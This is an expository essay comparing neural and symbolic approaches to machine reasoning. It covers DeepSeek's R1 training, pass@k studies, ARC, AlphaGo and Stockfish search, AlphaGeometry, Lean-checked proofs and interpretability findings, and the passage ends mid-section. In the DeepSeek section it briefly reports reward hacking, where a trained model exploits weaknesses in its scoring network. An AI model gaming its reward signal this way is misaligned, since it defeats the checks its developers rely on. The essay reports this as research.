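Suppose a model answers 145 + 372 four times and gets it right once. Ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 517 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 507 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
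| 417 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 526 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

With three right answers out of four, each right answer would score 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones therefore have the most influence. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that group.

Training then adjusts the weights to increase the average of

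min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βD

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps ρ within a set range around 1, which limits how much one lucky answer can change the model. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β is a small weight. An older method, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. DeepSeek's method uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves a great deal of memory.

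R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (the first version of the paper gave 71.0%). Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. Its solutions grew much longer during training. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often.

R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 75% on the 2025 contest, whose problems appeared after its training, so it had not simply memorized old answers. Extra attempts don't explain the gain over ordinary models, because taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

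### Two kinds of structure that DeepSeek dropped

DeepSeek's researchers also tried to guide the reasoning more closely. One method was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution as well as the result. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning it. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step is correct. The model being trained also learns to exploit weaknesses in the network that scores it, which is known as reward hacking, and retraining the scoring network takes more computation.

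The other method was tree search, modeled on AlphaGo. The program splits a solution into parts, explores several continuations of each, and uses a value network to estimate which are promising. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how far each branch could extend, but this could trap the search in mediocre solutions. Training a value network to judge unfinished reasoning also proved difficult.

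Both methods would have built in more human ideas about how reasoning is organized, and R1 did well without them. DeepSeek presents this as its own experience, not as proof that the methods can't work. Later in 2025, *DeepSearch* put tree search back into training, extending each branch by 256 tokens at a time. Longer extensions made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find.

### Where the logic is

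R1-Zero learned to reason explicitly without any hand-written rules of inference. Its prompt template included an instruction to reason but no definition of reasoning, and the rest came from pretraining and from the model's own successful attempts. This is strong evidence against the claim that a network can acquire explicit reasoning only if people build it in.

Advocates of hybrids can reply that people did write the checker, and that R1-Zero could not have improved without it. A compiler that runs test cases is a symbolic program. DeepSeek's researchers list a reliable verifier as one of three requirements, along with hard questions and enough computing power. They avoided using a neural network to grade R1-Zero's reasoning because of the risk of reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives automatic checking as a main reason reinforcement learning became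 central to reasoning models.

But a checker can contain very little logic. In mathematics, it only has to compare the model's answer with a known one. On CommonsenseQA, *STaR* checked whether the model had picked the same option as the answer key. DeepSeek's researchers also found that a language model can reliably judge whether a short answer matches a known one. Training depends on a trustworthy signal, and hand-written logic is one of several ways to get it. After training, the model keeps its gains even when it solves problems without the checker.

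*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes two tests of how such training affects a model's written reasoning. The first cuts the reasoning short, as Anthropic's researchers had done in 2023, to see how much the answer changes. The second asks another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Rewarding correct answers was not enough to make models do well on both tests, so the researchers had to reward causal importance and verifiability directly. A model that answers correctly therefore doesn't automatically produce explicit reasoning that people can check.

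### New ability, or better use of an old one?

R1-Zero may have learned to reason before the reinforcement learning began. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem, before and after such training. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, then

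pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent tries.

The trained models did better when given only a few tries at each problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of tries grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the single-try score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score for 256 tries. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

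Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. They concluded that the training makes models find good solutions more often but adds no new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend what the smaller model could solve.

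DeepSeek's results also depended heavily on the base model. Its first attempts with smaller models brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The web pages used to train R1's base model contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1 and so could not have learned from o1's solutions. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

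Critics of Yue's conclusion have a good argument about problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning improves small skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a thousand tries. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. In one sense the model already had the ability, but a user could reasonably call it new.

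Training for longer, or on better-chosen problems, may also change the result. In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that a small model trained for more than 2,000 steps could solve some kinds of problem on which its base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the standard method learns nothing from problems on which all the model's attempts fail, though these most require new reasoning. The paper reports that a curriculum, which arranges the training problems in a suitable order, can extend what the model can solve.

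Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether more training would change it. Their finding weakens the idea that reward creates reasoning from nothing, but it does not support the case for hand-written logic, because the base models had learned their reasoning from text.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known criticism of reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their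 own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping colored checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long written reasoning, and R1 with DeepSeek's ordinary model V3. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Claude with reasoning began to fail at Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, which takes 255 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they were well below their length limit.

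The models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm. This was the most damaging result for them, because following a given procedure should be easier than inventing one, and symbolic programs are good at exact execution. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing was harder than the length of its solution implies because the web has few examples of larger versions.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) soon followed as a reply, and its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It objects that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to type out very long answers, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. It also reports that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when allowed to write a short program that prints the moves.

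The objections are sound but don't explain all the failures. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so those results should not count against the models, but the version with three pairs is solvable. At ten tokens per move, the 255 moves needed for eight disks would take only about 2,550 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000, while the solution for 13 disks would exceed it. Errors also accumulate, as they do in long multiplication: at 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete 255 moves only 8% of the time. But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, because Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and failed before the fiftieth with 12.

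Later experiments partly supported each side. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that reasoning models could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable versions. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when they could work through it in stages. That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved it with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They used a small language model for one move at a time, took votes among its answers, and had hand-written software organize the steps and keep track of the disks. People also supplied the strategy.

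### ARC and the search for programs

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. As *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning* (2021) explains, he defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how good it is at any one task. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids that follow the same hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape", and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

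Chollet argued that solving such puzzles would take program search. A solver of this kind tries combinations of operations, such as "rotate" and "recolor", until one turns every example input into its output. A library of 100 operations already allows 100 million sequences of four. For several years the results supported him. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest in 2020 scored about 20% by searching through hand-written operations, and similar systems led for the next three years.

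Deep learning overtook them in 2024. The system with the best contest score that year, 53.5%, used test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before answering. In December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the new name for the original puzzles. OpenAI had included some of the public puzzles in its training data.

The foundation Chollet co-founded released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) lists resistance to brute-force program search among the benchmark's design goals. At least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle. In May 2025, o3 at its medium setting scored 3.0% on the benchmark. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

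| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | What is known of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium), May 2025 | 3.0% | Not given here | Reasoning model alone |
| NVARC, 2025 contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 | Test-time training and 266,000 generated puzzles |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 | Reasoning model alone |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | Repeated attempts and corrections |
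| Johan Land's system, 2026 | 72.9% | $38.90 | Three models write programs; other model calls rank the results |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 92.5% | Not given here | Training data not public |

The scores are not strictly comparable, since the contest used a fully private set of puzzles and a small computing budget. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Land's system tests the models' programs by running them in an isolated environment. This is program search, so Chollet was partly right. But language models write the programs, and nobody has to supply a list of puzzle operations.

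Other systems did not use such a search. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with only 7 million weights that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another network, with 76,000 weights, solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, even though it trained only on the puzzle it was solving.

Chollet and colleagues now use "program" much more broadly, to include a network's weights and a chain of thought, which they call a program in natural language. They see the common element in the successful systems as a refinement loop, which uses feedback to improve a candidate solution step by step. This description is useful, but it makes the original prediction, that ARC would require program search, hard to refute, much as a wide definition of "symbolic" does. The prediction has failed in the narrower sense of 2020, when people wrote the operations and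 a conventional program combined them.

Chollet and colleagues regard reasoning models as an advance comparable to the transformer, but argue that they reason well only in areas that their training data cover and where answers can be checked, limits that people do not have. Even ARC may no longer be unfamiliar to the models. In the foundation's tests, a version of Gemini 3 used ARC's color code for the numbers in a grid, though the prompt had not mentioned it. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues judged that high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 mainly required engineering, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score six months later supports that judgment. They thought that matching human efficiency would still take new ideas, including a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. Their next test, ARC-AGI-3, requires players to explore unfamiliar games without instructions.

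## Game search and proof checkers joined to networks

DeepSeek gave up on tree search for text, but hand-written search is central to the best game-playing programs, and hand-written checkers have been part of several of AI's best results in mathematics. Marcus and other advocates of hybrids cite these systems as successes. They are the strongest cases for adding explicit logic, and researchers have measured how well many of them perform without the symbolic part or without the network.

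### AlphaGo's tree search

A program could in theory play Go perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but with about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game, there are far too many. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how DeepMind's AlphaGo used two kinds of network to narrow the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can mostly ignore the unlikely ones. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow every continuation to the end.

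The first policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games and predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and the value network learned from the results of such games. During a game, a hand-written program repeats the following steps thousands of times per move:

1. Starting from the current position, follow moves down the tree of continuations explored so far, choosing the most promising move at each point.
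2. On reaching a new position, run the policy network to get probabilities for the moves from there.
3. Estimate the result by averaging the value network's estimate with the outcome of one quick game played to the end by a much simpler policy.
4. Update the record of every move along the path.

AlphaGo then plays the move it has tried most often. Leaving out a constant factor, the most promising move in step 1 is the one with the highest

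Q + P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average result, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose one move has averaged 0.50 over nine tries and has a P of 0.6. Its total is 0.50 + 0.6/(1 + 9) = 0.56. Another move has averaged 0.45 in a single try and has a P of 0.3, so its total is 0.45 + 0.3/(1 + 1) = 0.60. The search tries the second move next, despite its lower average, because one try is little evidence of its strength.

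AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Without search, the self-trained policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 games per move. In the full program, however, the policy network trained only on human games worked better than the stronger self-trained one. Silver and colleagues suggested that people choose from a wider range of good moves, which gives the search more promising options to explore.

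### Less human knowledge, the same kind of search

Over the next three years DeepMind removed most of the human knowledge from this design. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It started with random moves and played against itself, using search for every move. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices. The improved network then made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

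The researchers also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, having it play the move it rated most probable. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. By the usual formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though nobody can measure such odds directly.

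A single pass of the new network, without search, was still almost as strong as the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui two years earlier, which combined networks with search and was rated 3,144. Adding search to the new network made it far stronger. One reason may be the limit on serial computation discussed earlier. In a "ladder", a forced chase that can cross the whole Go board, each move depends on the one before. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn to read them early.

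Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Their program, AlphaZero, received only the rules of each game. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program with a hand-written method of evaluating positions. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, because its network picked out the lines worth examining.

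AlphaZero still needed the written rules because its search has to work out the board position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced these rules with learned functions. One function turns the current position into a vector. A second takes a vector and a possible move and produces the vector for the resulting position. A third estimates from any vector which moves are good and who will win. Training does not require the vectors to describe the board, as long as the estimates are right. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its search looked ahead without written rules, although a conventional program still ran the actual games and determined the winner.

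MuZero is therefore a hybrid. People wrote its search procedure and can read it, but the search works on vectors in which nobody can read the rules of chess. More thinking time kept making MuZero stronger at Go, but it helped only a little in Atari video games, where the network played well with almost no search. Search mattered more during training. A version trained for *Ms. Pac-Man* by a standard method without search learned much more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

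### Chess with and without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. The program plays whichever legal move the network scores highest.

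The network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. Few of the positions in these games could have been in its training data, so it wasn't relying on memory. In a computer tournament, it was weaker than the programs that used search. The ratings below come from that tournament and can't be compared with ratings against people or with the Go ratings above. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

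| Program | Best version without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| DeepMind's transformer | 2,299 | None |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, with 0.05 seconds for each legal move | Not tested | 2,711 |
| Stockfish 16, with 1.5 seconds for each position | Not tested | 2,935 |

Search added between 400 and 500 Elo points to both AlphaZero and Leela, enough to score more than 90% against the same network without search. The table probably understates what search can add, because these versions ran only 400 simulations per move, while AlphaZero had a minute per move in its match against Stockfish.

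The transformer shows that a program can play like a grandmaster without searching. But, like the networks that learned arithmetic from generated sums, it owed its skill to a hand-written program. Its training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing. The transformer also did not fully absorb Stockfish's search, since the version of Stockfish that produced the estimates was still about 400 points stronger.

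Stockfish moved in the opposite direction, adding a network to a hand-written search. The search skips lines that cannot affect the decision. For example, if one move secures at least a draw and the first reply to another move wins for the opponent, the program can skip the remaining replies to that second move. Stockfish once evaluated the position at the end of each line with a formula, written by experts, that covered such things as material and king safety. In August 2020 its developers added a small network as an alternative. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, this gained about 90 rating points, and in one test of 60,000 games the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543.

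In early 2024, Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written formula altogether. They have kept the search, and their choice of inputs for the network still reflects some chess knowledge. Version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18, partly from new inputs that describe pairs of pawns. The developers now train the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network.

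*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, combines a learned evaluation with a hand-written search that contains many chess-specific tricks. No language model was then known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. Chess is good evidence that explicit search can be useful even when networks are strong, but much weaker evidence for hand-coding expert judgment, which learning has replaced even in Stockfish.

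### AlphaGeometry and its missing points

In school geometry, a proof often depends on adding a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, built AlphaGeometry around this difficulty. A deduction engine written by people does the proving, and a language model proposes what to add. The method can be illustrated with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, where the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

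1. The engine applies its rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. A second part of the engine uses algebra to combine equations about angles, lengths and ratios.
2. If the engine gets stuck, as it does here, the language model reads the problem and proposes a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with the extra point. It now knows that BD = DC. Since AB = AC and both halves of the triangle share the side AD, the two halves have equal sides and therefore equal angles.

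On harder problems the two programs keep taking turns. The engine does all the deducing, so the language model can propose a useless point but can't make a false deduction.

The engine also produced all the training data, which included no human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine work out what followed from them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion. These proofs, about 9% of the 100 million in the training set, served as examples of useful constructions.

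AlphaGeometry and several partial or alternative systems were tested on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, writing complete proofs | 0 |
| Deduction rules only | 7 |
| Deduction rules and algebra | 14 |
| Rules and algebra, with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules and algebra, with points from hand-written guidelines | 18 |
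| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

On these figures, the engine could solve 14 problems by itself and the trained network added 11, so both parts seemed essential. *Solving olympiad geometry* credited Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, with solving 10 of the problems. But *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that Wu's method can solve 15 of the same problems without a network, and that together with AlphaGeometry it solves 27.

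Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, then replaced AlphaGeometry's network with random selection. They wrote a faster deduction engine, which solved 25 problems by trying thousands of randomly chosen constructions. When they favored points with some special property, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle in the diagram, it solved 28. On a larger set of 409 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and the favored points 64%. The two methods without a network made 2,048 attempts at each problem.

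Here the network turned out to be the replaceable part, which is the reverse of what ablations of hybrid systems usually show. The comparison isn't quite fair to AlphaGeometry, however. Duan's engine ran about 20 times faster and could handle two descriptions of the same point, which AlphaGeometry's could not. On the larger set, AlphaGeometry also had a much smaller search budget than in the original experiments. Running the original network with the new engine would be a cleaner test. Learned suggestions may also matter more on hard problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that a successor with several larger language models and a better engine solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original.

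Hand-written logic guarantees a correct answer only if people wrote it correctly. Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong because one step assumed, without proof, that three points lay on a line.

### Lean and AlphaProof

Proof assistants reduce the risk of such errors by having a small core program check every proof, so only the core has to be free of mistakes. The most widely used one in AI research is Lean. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one starts with a = 2m and b = 2n and must find a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. Finding k takes an idea, which can come from a person or a network, and Lean then checks it mechanically. With k = m + n, Lean can confirm that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), but with k = m × n the proof fails.

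*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from proofs checked in Lean much as AlphaZero learned from games. A language model first translated mathematics problems into Lean, producing 80 million statements according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. Its network proposes the next step of a proof, a tree search explores the possibilities, and Lean determines which steps are valid and what remains to be shown. Successful proofs become training data, and the improved network goes on to harder statements.

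The reward depends on Lean's check of every step of a proof, whereas DeepSeek's checker for mathematics compared only final answers. Most olympiad problems ask for a proof, so a reward for the final answer is much less useful. Errors in translating problems into Lean do little harm during training, because a mistranslated statement can still have a proof that Lean can check.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO, a silver-medal score. Outside mathematicians graded the solutions. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that the result took several days of computation. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature Asia reports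 that the researchers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

Researchers can't measure Lean's contribution to AlphaProof by removing Lean, because both the training and the search depend on it. The closest alternative is to compare AlphaProof with systems that wrote their proofs without Lean.

### Olympiad proofs in ordinary prose

The 2025 IMO made that comparison possible. An experimental reasoning model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Both worked in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit and without a proof assistant. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's proofs, so Google's result was checked more independently.

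One of the five problems was in geometry, where GPT-4 had scored zero and AlphaGeometry had needed its deduction engine. So within two years of AlphaGeometry, general models could prove at least some olympiad geometry problems without such an engine.

Systems that wrote their proofs in Lean also did well. The start-up Harmonic reported formal proofs of five problems, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved four by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. None of these systems solved the sixth problem. Scientific American asked two members of OpenAI's team why their model's failure to answer that problem was a step toward solving "hallucination". A system that writes proofs in prose without a checker is much more useful if it can stop when it has no proof, since an expert can take a long time to detect a false one.

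The contest showed that a network can produce proofs at this level without a formal checker. It is weaker evidence that a network can be trained without one, because the companies published few details of their methods and may have used a checker to supply some of the rewards. Experienced graders can also check olympiad proofs written in prose quickly, because the problems have known solutions and the arguments are only a few pages long.

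### Research mathematics in 2026

Research results are harder to grade because there may be no known solution and few people who can judge a new one. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge in which specialists set questions from their own research. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". The attempts were written as ordinary mathematical arguments, so the model could produce a proof without anyone knowing whether it was correct.

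That May, OpenAI shared an unreleased model's disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points in a plane. In August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which claims to solve or make substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. According to the company's description, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

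By this account, Lean was used after the discoveries. Unlike AlphaProof, the model found the ideas without a formal checker to confirm each step, though Lean could have helped earlier by supplying rewards in training. This order of work supports the view that networks can find advanced proofs by reasoning in text. A formal check is still valuable because OpenAI was asking mathematicians to believe ten surprising results at once, with 249 pages of argument.

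Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no uses of "sorry", a keyword that lets an author leave a gap in a proof. The files are public, so anyone can run Lean on them without trusting OpenAI or its model. A company's benchmark score doesn't allow this kind of independent check. But Lean checks only whether the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions in the files. A person still has to make sure that the formal theorem matches the famous problem and that the files contain no extra assumptions or unusually convenient definitions.

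Checking proofs in Lean also doesn't measure how reliable the model is. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Ten correct proofs could come from ten attempts or from a thousand. In September, OpenAI claimed that the released model, GPT-6 Astra, had made further progress on open problems, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google had also reported advances. Such announcements are stronger evidence that networks can sometimes produce new mathematics than they are of how often networks succeed.

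In chess and Go, hand-written search still makes a strong network much stronger during play. In mathematics, networks now supply most of the ideas and can also write out the deductions, even in geometry. A checker helps most by rewarding valid proofs during training and confirming the result afterwards. For olympiad problems, a good grader can confirm the result instead. For the August results, Lean can replace checking 249 pages of argument with reading the formal statements of ten theorems and the definitions they rely on.

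## Readable algorithms found in networks and put into them since 2022

People wrote Stockfish's search and Lean's checker, which run beside a network. Training can also produce an algorithm inside the network itself, and since 2022 researchers have reconstructed a few of these from the weights. Others have tried to build readable algorithms into networks, which tests whether hand-written logic still helps.

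### Addition on a clock face

Modular arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this kind of delayed jump.

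From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles by identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

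For 9 and 5 these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer c:

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) · cos c + sin(a + b) · sin c

Two o'clock scores 1, one and three o'clock score 0.87, and the other hours score less. With 113 numbers the margin would be tiny, since the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network widens the margin by adding up the scores from five clocks whose hands move at different speeds. In the 12-hour example, if a second clock's hand moves 150° per hour, one and three o'clock score −0.87 on it, which cancels their 0.87 on the first clock. The right answer then has a total of 2, and no other answer has more than 1.

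Ablations support this account. Removing any of the five speeds from the network's outputs clearly worsened its performance, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%. Replacing the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas did not change its accuracy. The circuit formed well before the jump in accuracy. The jump came when a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers.

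Here training on examples alone produced a general method that a person can read and check, but it is general only within its task. The network has a separate input for each of the 113 numbers and doesn't represent digits, so it can't add 145 and 372. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other training settings led to different circuits for the same task, and proposes that they are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

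A circuit can also look unreadable because the analyst is using the wrong mathematics. Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use a jumble of frequencies until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they turn multiplication into addition. When numbers wrap around at 7, for example, 3² is 2, 3³ is 6 and 3⁵ is 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5.

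### Variables in a language model

Modular addition is a toy problem, but in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found something comparable in a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. They gave the model sequences of random words in the patterns Marcus had played to infants, ABA and ABB. After two examples and the start of a third, it completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time. For example, "lamp river lamp, cloud shoe cloud, fork tree" should continue with "fork".

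The researchers traced this to three groups of attention heads, the components that let one position in a text draw on information from others:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads link the second "lamp" to the first and pass on mainly the first one's position in the example, not the word itself. They do the same for "cloud", so the result works like the variable A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these variables to predict that an A comes next.
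3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that is A in the unfinished example, which is "fork".

To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the heads' activity from one prompt into the other shifted the model toward the answer that the other rule would give. When they switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effect, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers reduced it to zero only when almost none were left.

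This is close to the evidence that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires. The model has an internal part that stays much the same whatever word fills the role, and changing that part changes the answer. This supports the second option in their dilemma, that a systematic network implements a symbol system. Yang and colleagues accept that networks need such a system for this task, but add that the result contradicts the claim that it must be innate, because the model acquired it through training.

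The variables are only approximate, though, because they keep some trace of the particular words. That makes the model more like Pinker and Prince's middle case than a computer running a program. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces may explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The evidence also comes from only two patterns, which are a small sample of thought.

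### When training produces symbols

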